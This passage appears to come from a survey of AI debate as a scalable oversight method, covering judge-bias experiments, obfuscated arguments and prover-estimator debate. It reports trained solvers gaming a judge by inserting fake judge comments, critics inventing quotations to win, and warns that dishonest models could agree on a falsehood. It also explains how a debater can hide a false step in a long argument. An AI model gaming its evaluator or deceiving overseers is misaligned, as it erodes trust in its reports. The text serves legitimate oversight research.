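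Replying for her co-authors, Bridgers distinguished two kinds of accuracy. People can be inaccurate about their own values in practice, for instance when they are short of time. But something is a human value only if people hold it, so an AI's action cannot be in line with human values if no human would endorse it under the best conditions. She conceded that "accuracy" was a misleading word and proposed saying that humans are by definition the *source* of information about human values, however hard that information is to get.

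The commenter agreed with this version, which is weaker than the claim that the ideal verdict defines the right answer. It rules out actions that nobody would endorse, but it doesn't make an action right just because one judge endorses it, and it leaves open which conditions are best. Ruth and Omar are both sources of information about human values, but a system that took both into account would still have to decide what to do about meat.

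They continued to disagree about how to use this information. Bridgers suggested improving people's answers through deliberation, help from AI and incentives to think carefully. For example, people could discuss a series of questions, and an AI could turn their answers into a set of principles. People could then criticize the principles, and the AI could point out inconsistencies in their criticisms.

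The commenter thought this plan was doomed because people aren't consistent enough even in neutral settings, and their conclusions change with how an argument is framed or what they have read. Some people might also regard their snap judgments as an important part of being human, rather than as errors to remove. The commenter wanted AI to learn an account of human values that is robust to inconsistency and disagreement. A committee reviewing an AI's proposal is a physical system, so a sufficiently capable AI could predict the committee's response without the committee having to meet. The model in market making has a similar prediction task.

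In the last reply in the discussion of *Human AI complementarity a goal for amplified oversight*, Bridgers asked how anyone would know that the predictions were accurate. She argued that people would have to keep checking them, because values change and an AI might behave differently once it was in use. We can check a predicted sum with arithmetic, but to check a prediction of what a committee would endorse, we have to ask a committee, and its answer may depend on who is on it and which arguments they hear first.

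## Scientific claims the judge already doubts or believes: experiments on truth and persuasion

Whether an airline has ever flown passengers faster than sound does not depend on the judge's values. Many judges will still have an opinion about it before the debate starts, and that opinion can affect how they hear the arguments.

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether one believes its conclusion, instead of by whether the conclusion follows. For example, the argument "every planet in the solar system orbits the Sun, and Jupiter orbits the Sun, so Jupiter is a planet" is easy to accept because its conclusion is true, but the same reasoning would make Halley's Comet a planet. Confirmation bias is the broader tendency to look for and trust information that supports what one already believes. Professional experience doesn't remove such habits. Liu and colleagues note that even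 trained judges show hindsight bias and make errors in statistical reasoning.

Both biases give a debater a reason to side with the judge, whatever the evidence.

### Debate as an amplifier

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that debate amplifies the strengths or weaknesses the judge already has. For example, two judges might both doubt that supersonic passenger flights existed. When Alice tells them that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976, one judge might believe her and correct a mistake they would have made without the debate. The other might dismiss her claim and accept Bob's story that Concorde was only a test program, which would give them a new reason to keep their false belief.

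Irving and Askell therefore conjecture that debate works only for judges above some threshold of ability. They call this "only intuition" and mention two ways it could be wrong. The range of ability between clear success and clear failure might be very wide, or the threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall below it on many of them. They did not know which side of the threshold people are on.

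To test the conjecture, experimenters need questions with known answers, false answers that sound plausible, and debaters who know more than the judge. The debaters must also be good at winning, including by lying, because the conjecture is about how judges cope with strong debaters. People are often poor liars. In OpenAI's informal debates about a hidden photograph, a judge could have exposed the liar by giving each debater 15 seconds to name as many details as possible. An AI system might invent details as quickly as it could report real ones, so a judge who succeeds against human liars may not succeed against AI ones.

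OpenAI also tried debates between experts in theoretical computer science. In one, the judge sided with the liar after misunderstanding the question, and the honest expert never noticed the misunderstanding. In a later debate on a different question, the judge could ask questions throughout, and both the judge and several people who read the finished transcript identified the honest debater. The trials involved only a handful of people, but they show that a judge can reach a false verdict without being biased.

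### People judging ten discoveries

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports the most direct test of judges with prior opinions. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, including supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and images of black holes. For each topic, they wrote a true and a false general belief, such as that people have or have not built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. They also wrote ten pairs of more specific statements per topic, with one true and one false statement in each pair.

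One pair concerns American policy in the 1970s. The true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so constrained an existing market. The false one is that the government funded exploratory research and dropped the idea after concluding that such flights were not viable. Anyone who thinks that supersonic aircraft don't exist will find the false statement more natural.

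Two copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair of statements. Each copy defended its assigned statement in three turns of at most 100 words, and both wrote at the same time so that neither gained from speaking second. In the debate about supersonic flight, one debater cited Concorde, and the other replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist.

The researchers recruited about 690 people online for five experiments and kept 507 after removing those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly. In the basic debate experiment, 92 people chose between two statements, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read one debate and answered again. In a comparison experiment, 80 people questioned a single model assigned to argue for one statement, which could be true or false. Researchers call this arrangement consultancy.

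| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right beforehand | 38 (41%) | 41 (51%) |
| Right afterward | 53 (58%) | 39 (49%) |
| Switched from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Switched from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Average confidence | 58 → 68 | 57 → 73 |

Debate mostly changed minds in the right direction. Of the 54 people who started out wrong, 35% switched to the true statement, while 11% of the 38 who started out right switched to the false one. In consultancy, people were persuaded to switch about as often when they had started out right (44%) as when they had started out wrong (41%), yet their confidence rose more than it did after debate.

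Among the 45 people who began with the false general belief, the number who chose the true specific statement rose from 9 to 20 after the debate, while 25 still chose the false one. Among the 47 who began with the true general belief, the number who chose the true statement rose from 29 to 33. A strong belief bias would have made the first group hard to persuade, yet it improved more. But that group also had more room to improve, and neither group's gain is statistically significant on its own.

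The overall improvement is statistically significant, but accuracy was low to begin with. People guessing at random would get 46 of 92 questions right on average, and would get 53 or more right about 9% of the time. The experiment is therefore better evidence that debate corrected some of the errors caused by false beliefs than that it made people reliable.

The researchers deliberately chose unfamiliar topics, so most of the beliefs were probably weak. People hold stronger beliefs about politically charged subjects, but those subjects often lack an agreed answer to score against. Rahman and colleagues (2025) ran similar debates about COVID-19 and climate change, and their human judges gained less. Even on technical topics, the right answer can be debatable. The general belief that counts as true for 3D printing is that it has "enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs", but whether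 it has depends on what one counts as an organ. No outside experts checked the statements.

It is also unclear whether people learned anything beyond the answer to one question. In another of the experiments, 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They got 58% right, compared with 51% on the original question before reading the debate. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carries over, but the result is statistically compatible with guessing.

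Combining several people's verdicts produced the highest accuracy. The researchers put judges of the same debate into artificial groups of three and took the majority answer, which was right 43% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more confident judges more weight raised these figures to 46% and 65%. But in groups that talked for a few minutes after the debate, accuracy went from 63% to 62% while average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

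### The same debates before AI judges

The researchers also gave the debates to AI models, most of them weaker than the debaters. These models already knew many of the answers, as their accuracy before the debate shows:

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
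| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma, a small model, are statistically significant. Gemma would have done better without the debate, as the threshold conjecture predicts for a weak judge.

To study prior beliefs, the researchers told each model which general belief to hold. Debate, in which the model heard both sides, moved Claude Sonnet 4 further toward the belief it had been given. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with the true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with the false one. Consultancy, in which it heard only one side, moved it away from the belief it had been given. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 75% with the true belief and rose from 11% to 21% with the false one.

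This looks like the amplification that Irving and Askell described, except that the direction depended on the model's starting belief, since its ability was the same in both cases. But the model was instructed both to answer from its assigned perspective and to revise that perspective if the debate gave it strong reasons, so the result may partly show how it resolved conflicting instructions. Other models behaved differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20% when told to hold the false belief.

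The difference between people and models may also depend less on skill at judging than on prior knowledge. The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Many of the people had probably never heard the relevant facts. The models' training data probably included them, so models with no assigned belief had little to learn from the debate, while models assigned a false belief had to override an instruction.

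When AI judges discussed the debates in panels, the majority tended to prevail. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outnumbered judges gave up a right answer 26% of the time and a wrong answer 18% of the time. In panels of different models, outnumbered judges were more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one. Adding copies of one judge therefore doesn't correct a systematic error they all share.

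### Research that increases confidence in a wrong answer

People in the consultancy experiment could only question the model. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied people who could check an AI's answer for themselves. They recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom and gave each of them 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an artificial language. For each question, a participant:

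1. estimated how likely each answer was;
2. read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that its answers were right most of the time but not always;
3. estimated the probabilities again;
4. spent about 20 minutes researching the question online and gave a final estimate.

Half of the participants also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research. The list didn't help, as participants who had it were right 73% of the time and the others 74%. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so participants would have done at least as well by accepting all of them without doing any research.

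The research even made people more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers, although less so than in its right ones. Many participants treated a failure to find contrary evidence as support. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Such information would often have been hard to find. When GPT-4 was wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggested research questions were likely to lead a layperson toward the right answer.

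A debate opponent is supposed to supply the contrary evidence that these participants didn't find. In a preliminary experiment with 192 people, Recchia and colleagues tested a one-turn version of debate, in which an older model wrote one argument for each answer. The model was right 75% of the time by itself. People who could chat with it were right 69% of the time, and people who also read the two arguments were right 73% of the time. The arguments may have made people more accurate, but those who read them still did no better than the model alone.

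Earlier work had seemed more encouraging. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people chatting with a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model could alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the transcripts, they found that on general-knowledge questions, people did best when they didn't consult the model, and each additional message was associated with about 7% lower odds of a right answer. They suggest that many people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

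Suppose, as an invented example, that a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and the model is right on 70% of all questions, whether or not the person knows the answer. The person answers the 30% they know and copies the model on the rest, which gets another 49% of the total right. The combined score is 79%, higher than either would get alone, although nobody has checked the model's reasoning. This strategy offers no protection if the model becomes deceptive on exactly the questions the person doesn't know.

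The reanalysis does not prove that people followed this strategy, since they may also have talked longer about harder questions. But it raises the standard for debate. In the consultancy experiment on the ten discoveries, the model had to defend false statements as well as true ones. A model that chooses its own answer, as GPT-4 did for the freelancers, is usually right, which makes it much harder to beat. Recchia and colleagues know of no published test in which any oversight method did better than this with human judges and a leading model.

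### Hidden passages and visible problems

In many experiments between 2022 and 2024, debaters could read a long story that was hidden from the judge, who had to answer a question about it from their arguments. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that one or two turns of argument didn't help human judges. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters were skilled people, and Khan and colleagues (2024) got good results with AI debaters, especially after optimizing them for persuasiveness. But when Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges on mathematics, coding and logic problems that the judges could read in full, the gains were smaller and less consistent. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) write in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that this suggests some of the earlier benefit came from debaters finding evidence for the judge, not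 from better checking.

Elasky and colleagues removed this advantage in their experiments. One model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic accepted or rejected the solution and gave reasons. A weaker model with access to the whole problem and the solution then judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the same judge also assessed solutions with the solver's arguments but no critic. The experiments used 976 programming problems, 120 puzzles and five pairs of debater and judge models.

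They scored judges on identifying both correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approved everything would do badly. The critic raised the score by 14 to 16 points for three pairs (only 7 for one of them under simpler instructions) and made no significant difference for the other two. For the three pairs that improved, judges approved wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected hardly any more of the right ones.

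Debate helped only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at recognizing correct solutions and the judge also checked what the critic said. In the unsuccessful pairs, the critics were no better than the judges, and the judges also seemed to stop reasoning independently. When gpt-oss-20B, one of these judges, reached a correct verdict without a critic, it had worked through the solution itself in 67–82% of cases. With a critic, this fell to 16–31%, and the judge often just summarized what the critic had said.

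Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but the result suggests a change to the threshold conjecture. The ability a judge needs may depend on the critic's ability rather than being a fixed level. A judge may also need the habit of checking, which ability doesn't guarantee. Under the conjecture, debate should make judges who fall below the threshold worse, but in the two unsuccessful pairs it neither helped the judges nor made them noticeably worse.

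Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. For the three successful pairs, judges reached the same verdict with and without the later rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. One counterexample is enough to show that a program is wrong, which may explain why the rebuttals changed so few verdicts in these tasks.

### Training against a fixed judge

None of these experiments trained the debaters on the judge's verdicts, so the debaters had no chance to learn the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues trained their solver and critic on mathematics problems with the same weaker judge throughout, so both had a chance to learn that judge's weaknesses.

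The most important difference between training with and without a critic appeared after accuracy had peaked. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the solver's accuracy fell. The solver had learned tricks such as inserting comments that seemed to come from the judge. It did this in about 90% of its answers by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge checked less and less, and its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

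With a critic limited to 150 words, the judge stayed about as accurate as before and the solver kept its gains. This stability matters when nobody knows the right answers, because a developer then can't tell when to stop training. At its peak, debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's unaided verdicts and training on the true answers.

It did not close the rest of the gap. Accuracy leveled off about 40% of the way through training. The researchers matched solvers and critics from different stages of training against each other and found that neither role was clearly improving by that point. They do not know why progress stopped.

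A further experiment suggests one reason. The researchers gave the critic access to the true answers during training. It learned to say accurately whether a solution was correct, but when its task was instead to convince the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge may have been too hard to sway, or its reactions too inconsistent for the critic to learn from. In either case, a critic that can recognize the truth could still have trouble convincing this judge of it.

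The critics often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. Some complained about trivial ambiguities, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length, the critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply raised accuracy almost to the level reached with the stronger judge and no reply. Rebuttals may therefore matter more for weak judges, and for critics that have learned to bluff, than the results of Elasky and colleagues suggest.

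Kenton and colleagues think that, unless developers restrict them, debaters will learn to exploit the judge, as the critic did when it had no word limit. They also cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which solvers became more accurate while critics learned to win with spurious objections.

### Letting the debaters agree

If competition gives debaters a reason to mislead, cooperation might work better. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, compared debate with a procedure in which two AI models try to find the source of their disagreement and may change their minds. They used 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed and exactly one of them was right. Weaker models acted as judges. Average accuracy was as follows:

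| Procedure | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two separate arguments, with no interaction | 57.0% |
| Collaboration | 62.1% |

One of the two answers was always right, so a judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. After a debate, judges did no better than that on average, and they did much worse on some of the hardest questions, which came from a test called Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, chose the right answer in only 33% to 35% of its debates about those questions. Judges did better when the same two models argued separately, so the exchange itself seems to have confused the judges.

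Collaboration is a weaker alternative than its score suggests. The two models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607, so the judge provided hardly any oversight. Always siding with the more accurate model of each pair would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than collaboration, though a judge wouldn't necessarily know which model that was. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably. Dishonest models could agree on a falsehood, and nobody would have a reason to expose it.

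The comparison gives the threshold conjecture some support. With one pair of debaters, collaboration beat debate by 6.3 points for the judges who did worst alone, while debate beat collaboration by about 3 points for those who did better. Stronger judges may learn from a dispute that only confuses weaker ones.

### What a score can show about the ideal verdict

If the verdict is read as evidence of the correct answer, the experiments measure how strong that evidence is. Suppose someone has no idea which of two statements about supersonic flight is true and learns only which one a judge chose after a debate. Since 58% of the human verdicts were right, the odds in favor of the chosen statement rise from even to about 1.4 to 1. A confidence-weighted vote among three judges raises them to about 1.9 to 1. In a larger sample that included people from the discussion experiment, judges who were at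 least 75% confident were right 74% of the time, which gives odds of about 2.8 to 1. All of these verdicts are weak evidence compared with looking up the facts about Concorde.

These figures describe actual debates, and the ideal verdict could be better or worse. Claude Opus 4.5 had no training in winning these debates, so an honest debater might have missed a fact that would have convinced a doubtful judge, and a dishonest one might have missed a more persuasive lie. The effect of improving the debaters is more informative. When Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive, judges became more accurate, as one would expect if the ideal verdict tracked the truth. The experiment by Kenton and colleagues provides evidence against this, because practice made the unrestricted critic better at winning against correct solutions.

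The success with hidden passages supports using the verdict as evidence on questions where the judge lacks information, including many about the ten discoveries. A judge who has never heard of Concorde, for example, may only need to learn one fact, and both debaters know that the judge could check it. The success is weaker evidence about questions where the judge has all the information but cannot follow the reasoning. On those questions, the best support for the verdict comes from the three successful pairs tested by Elasky and colleagues, and the strongest evidence against it comes from the debates about Humanity's Last Exam.

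None of the experiments can test whether the ideal verdict defines the correct answer, because they all score verdicts against an answer that someone fixed in advance. A person who accepts this definition could say that the 39 people who chose the false statement read debates that weren't ideal, or that the debates were ideal and the answer key was wrong, and no score could refute either claim.

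## An argument with a flaw that neither debater can find: what "ideal" debate means

We can reasonably blame a wrong verdict on debaters who fell short of ideal debate only if we know what ideal debaters would have done. In ideal debate, neither debater could do better by arguing differently. But suppose Bob knows that Alice's argument contains a false step and can't feasibly find it. He could do better in the sense that pointing to the false step would win, but not in the sense of being able to choose that move, because he doesn't know where to point.

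### The physics debates

The problem came up in the debates between people that OpenAI ran in 2019. Barnes and colleagues took questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. One question is what happens to the water level as a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. In each debate, one debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a clearly worse one. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

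Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with very smart judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored questions or pretended not to understand them. In response, the researchers added cross-examination and rules that narrowed each round to one disputed claim. But an argument still stood if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it.

Barnes ran into this weakness while playing both sides of a debate about whether water squirts farther from one of two pipes. She believed that without friction both jets must reach equally far, or someone could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, which implies that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. This seemed to show that one pipe had higher pressure and therefore a longer jet. Friction couldn't explain the difference, because the principle also assumes that no energy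 is lost. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure the argument was wrong but couldn't say which step failed.

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* named this the obfuscated arguments problem. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither can feasibly find the flaw. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could build such an argument for every physics question they were studying. The evidence is limited because they constructed the arguments themselves. Nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, according to a reply to a reader's question.

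### How to hide a false step

Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim, F. She picks a statement, A, that has a 50% chance of being true as far as anyone can tell. She then claims that A is true, and that if A is true, so is F. Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is true, the second claim is false, because F is false. If A is false, the first claim is false. (The second is then true, because logicians count an if-statement as false only when its first part is true and its second part is false.)

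Alice can defend each claim the same way, with a new statement, which gives four claims, only one of them false. After thirteen rounds of splitting, there are 8,192 claims, and still only one is false.

In a physics debate, Alice looks for a claim that an honest debater might make. The claim should probably be true if her answer is right and have about a 50% chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She argues that the claim is true and supports her answer, then defends it with more claims of the same kind. She ends up either defending something true or with a set of false assumptions from which she can easily derive a false answer.

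Suppose one step in an argument of 10,000 steps is wrong, and Bob can check 50 at random. His chance of finding the wrong one is 50/10,000, or 0.5%. In 200 such debates, Bob would miss the error 199 times on average, and training would reward Alice each time. Bob's chances improve if the conclusion can be false only when many steps are wrong. If at least 500 of the 10,000 steps had to be wrong, 50 random checks would find an error about 92% of the time.

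Barnes and colleagues describe a counting problem in which Bob doesn't know which half Alice has misstated, as he always did when the debaters added up a list. Both debaters know the total count for a large range of numbers, but for most smaller ranges they have only good estimates. If Alice overstates the total by 8 and spreads the excess evenly over the two halves, each half is about 4 too high. Bob can't detect an error that small, so he has to choose a half at random. After six halvings there are 64 small ranges with about eight errors among them. The one range that the judge checks is correct about seven times in eight, so Alice usually wins.

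### Why the judge can't simply distrust long arguments

Honest arguments can be long, so a judge who refused to trust any long argument would reject some honest ones. Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes. Bob uses a test that doesn't reveal the factors to show that the number isn't prime, and he gives a two-step proof that the test works. Alice picks a number X and says that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of her claims is false, but he can't say which without making progress on factoring the number. Alice can likewise say that at least one step of his proof is false but that she can't tell which.

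If the debaters keep expanding both arguments, any step of Bob's that the judge checks will be correct, and so will almost any step of Alice's. In this case the judge might still learn to tell the two arguments apart, because finding factors is much harder than checking a proof about a test. Barnes and Christiano saw no comparable difference in the physics debates. Two of the honest arguments had about 30 claims each when less than half of the argument had been written out. To side with the honest debater on one of the final claims, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of it.

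A reader suggested that Bob could start a debate about whether Alice's argument was of the suspicious kind. The reply was that an expert's grounds for suspicion may be hard to defend in a debate. Someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that one approach is clean and another will get messy, but be unable to tell a judge why.

### Three ideals

Ideal debate could mean the result of the full argument tree, a debate between all-powerful debaters, or a debate between the best debaters that anyone could train.

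The full argument tree contains every argument and reply, and the judge picks a winner at the end of each line. We need a rule for combining these decisions. Suppose Alice has two possible openings and Bob has three replies to each, one of which defeats her. The judge sides with Alice on four of the six lines, but a strong Bob always wins because he chooses the reply that defeats her. To find the result of optimal play, we have to work backward from the ends of the lines, choosing the best option for whichever debater is speaking.

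Debaters with unlimited computing power would reach the same result by playing out a single line of debate, because they could foresee all the others. Irving and colleagues assume such debaters in their PSPACE theorem, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume them in the protocol where Bob points to one wrong line of a computation.

Trained debaters have limited computing power, so they can miss a flaw that the full tree would expose. They may also be worse than the best debaters that training could produce. This may have been true of the solver and critic that Kenton and colleagues trained, even though both had stopped improving.

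| Question | Full tree | Unlimited debaters | Best trained debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The total of a list, with a judge who checks every addition | Right | Right | Right |
| Whether a huge number is prime, when Alice hides the factors among many ranges | Right | Right | Depends on who wins if nobody finds the flaw |
| A handwritten 5 that a skilled liar can pass off as an 8 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong if the liar finds the right pixels |

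In the last row, more power doesn't bring the verdict closer to the truth, because it also makes the liar better at finding the judge's weaknesses.

In the middle row, the outcome depends on what counts as defeating an argument, which has little to do with primes. If an argument stands until someone refutes it, Alice's false argument wins. If Bob can defeat an argument just by saying that it probably contains an error somewhere, honest arguments of the same length lose too.

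Anyone who defines the correct answer as the ideal verdict has to choose among these ideals. If the standard is the best debaters that anyone can train, a number could be prime this year and composite next year because someone trained a better Bob. The other two ideals avoid this absurdity, but nobody can run them on a hard question. If the verdict is only evidence of the correct answer, the number was composite all along, and a better Bob makes the evidence more reliable.

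Both debaters could also write out their arguments in full, and a model trained to imitate a person could check every step. That would expose the flaw, but only if the arguments were short enough to write down. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if debaters can do only a polynomial amount of work, a judge can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA. MA consists of problems with a reasonably short proof that a fast checker, which may use random choices, can verify. PSPACE contains MA and is probably much larger.

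A version of the argument that people can follow may also be much longer than the AI's own reasoning. For example, if its length grew with the cube of the number of steps in the AI's reasoning, 1,000 steps would become a billion. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that the AI may be unable to produce the longer version even when its own is short.

### The full tree as an explicit target

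The safety case by Buhl and colleagues gives the most explicit account of what debate is supposed to approximate. They call the target M, a computation that would break a question into sub-claims in every possible way, pursue every sub-claim to the greatest depth and consult a simulated human judge at every end point. Debate is meant to give M's answers with a small fraction of the computation.

Matching M isn't enough for them, because they define honesty as giving correct answers. They therefore need to establish two claims:

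- At equilibrium, the trained system gives the same answers as M, or as a slightly disturbed version of M.
- For most tasks, all the slightly disturbed versions of M give true answers.

They use this indirect approach because nobody can check the system's answers against the truth on the questions debate is meant for. Obfuscated arguments are the main threat to the first claim, because limited debaters might not expose a flaw that M would. The second claim depends on the structure of the arguments, the quality of human judgment, and stability.

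The definition works only if breaking a question into sub-claims is a good way of finding the truth. Buhl and colleagues admit that it may not work for some truths that people know only from experience with many examples. An experienced researcher may be right that a project will fail but be unable to give a step-by-step argument for it. A more worrying possibility is that M might endorse falsehoods because a word changes meaning between sub-claims.

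In an example from the physics debates, an iceberg with a large air bubble floats in a full tub, and the air escapes. Alice argues that the iceberg's displacement increases, and that if it does, the water spills over. The first claim is true if "the iceberg" means only the ice, because more of the ice is now under water. The second is true if it means the ice and air together, but their combined displacement hasn't increased. If each judge sees only one of the claims, the judges might accept both.

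M would then conclude that the water spills over, however thoroughly it searched. If M's answer defined the truth, the water really would spill over. Cross-examination can help, because Bob can ask a copy of Alice what she means by "the iceberg" before she knows which claim he will challenge. The protocol Buhl and colleagues have in mind doesn't include cross-examination, but they hope later protocols will combine the two.

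The human judgments also have to be free of large systematic errors. Developers could check judges' answers against known answers in mathematics, but judges who do well there may do badly on questions nobody can check. On those questions, developers could look for known biases but might miss unknown ones. A simulated judge can add errors, and might deliberately misrepresent human judgment to help the system in training. One suggested remedy is to let debaters block claims that people are likely to get wrong, as in Irving's protocol.

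Training will reach only an approximate equilibrium, so M's final answer must be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of sub-claims don't change it. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to support this condition, and they leave the space for evidence blank. Their safety case excludes value judgments, so M never has to decide questions such as whether eating meat is wrong.

They conclude that current techniques can't support a strong safety case of this kind.

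### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's task from finding the flaw to estimating how likely each sub-claim is to be true. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice breaks the question into a few sub-claims that together settle it.
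3. Bob assigns probabilities to the sub-claims and to combinations of them, such as "exactly one of these is false".
4. Alice picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat the last three steps on that sub-claim until a person can judge what remains.

Alice gets a small reward at the start if her answer matches a yes or no that the protocol draws at random using Bob's probability. After that, whenever she correctly says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, she gains in proportion to his error. In the last round, his error is the difference between his estimate and the person's judgment. In earlier rounds, it is the difference between his estimate for a claim and what his estimates for its sub-claims imply. Bob loses whatever Alice gains from his errors.

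Suppose Alice claims that a huge composite number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. One range does, but neither debater knows which. Under the older rules, Bob has to pick a range, and he picks the right one a tenth of the time. If Alice keeps splitting the range he picks into ten, his chance of picking correctly in all four of the first four rounds is 1 in 10,000.

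Under the new rules, Bob runs a primality test and gives "prime" a probability close to zero. He then says that each of Alice's ten claims is 90% likely and that exactly one is false. Suppose a person judges the next claim directly, and Alice picks a range at random and says that 90% is too low. She gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, so on average she gains nothing. She also misses the initial reward, because the random draw almost always comes out "composite".

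Bob can't safely lie either. If he gives a true claim a low probability, an honest Alice can pursue that claim. Bob then either keeps giving wrong estimates until a person's judgment exposes them, or switches to accurate ones and contradicts his earlier ones. The possible rewards grow from round to round, so Alice then gains more than she lost before.

### Why delicate arguments lose

Because Bob is allowed to be unsure, Alice can't defend some honest arguments. Suppose her argument has 100 sub-claims, all true, and the conclusion follows only if every one is true. Bob says that each is 99% likely and that exactly one is false. He has given the true conclusion a probability of zero, but each of his estimates is wrong by only one percentage point, so Alice can gain only 0.01 by correcting one. If one of the 100 claims were false and nobody knew which, an honest Bob would give the same estimates.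 The protocol can't distinguish the two cases, so it rejects both arguments.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude such arguments with a stability condition. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every *p*, changing each sub-claim's answer with probability at most *p* changes the conclusion with probability at most ρ × *p*. If a claim depends on what a majority of papers found, and two-thirds support it, ρ is 4. For the argument with 100 necessary sub-claims, ρ is 100, because making one randomly chosen sub-claim false changes each answer with a probability of only 1% but always changes the conclusion.

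Alice needs only one stable argument for her answer. If every argument she can find is unstable, the protocol gives no answer, even if both debaters know the answer. According to Buhl and colleagues, this makes the protocol safe for all questions but useful only for stable ones.

### What the theorem guarantees

Let *d* be the number of levels of sub-claims. The theorem has two parts. An honest Alice who can answer every sub-question, and whose argument is ρ-stable, earns at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average, whatever Bob does. And for any strategy Alice might use, honest or not, there is a Bob who keeps her average reward to at most

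(share of her answers that are right) / ρ^(*d*+1) + η

where η is a small error that Bob can reduce by doing more work. With ρ = 4 and three levels, an honest Alice earns at least 1/256. If only 80% of her answers are right, she earns at most about 0.8/256, so telling the truth pays.

So if Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then adapts to it, more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of her answers are right at equilibrium. Here ε is a target that the developer chooses, not the judge's error rate. If ε is 1%, more than 95% of her answers are right. However, Alice must be able to answer the sub-questions, and her arguments must be stable. Each of these conditions may fail on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(*d*+1) of questions. With ε = 1%, ρ = 4 and three levels, that is about 4 questions in 100,000.

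Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's, but their bound on it contains the factor 2^(3*q), where *q* is the number of sub-claims at each step. For ten sub-claims, this factor is more than a billion. Their proof also constructs Bob with a procedure that requires the true answers. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but training would have to find him without those answers.

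An earlier version of the paper contained an error in the main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three researchers found and corrected the error and joined the paper as authors.

This guarantee also doesn't fit the original description of the ideal verdict. The person judges only the last small claim, so nobody reads the debate and endorses Alice's answer. A single debate produces a reward that is only imperfectly correlated with the truth. The theorem is that these rewards, averaged over many questions, favor an Alice who is usually right.

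### Guarantees for individual questions

In October 2026, Li and colleagues obtained a guarantee for each question separately. In their protocol, Bob either shows that Alice's argument is fragile or picks a sub-claim to examine. The protocol handles the same class of stable questions. Bob only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims, which determines how often he should pick each one. He doesn't have to estimate probabilities or know whether any sub-claim is false.

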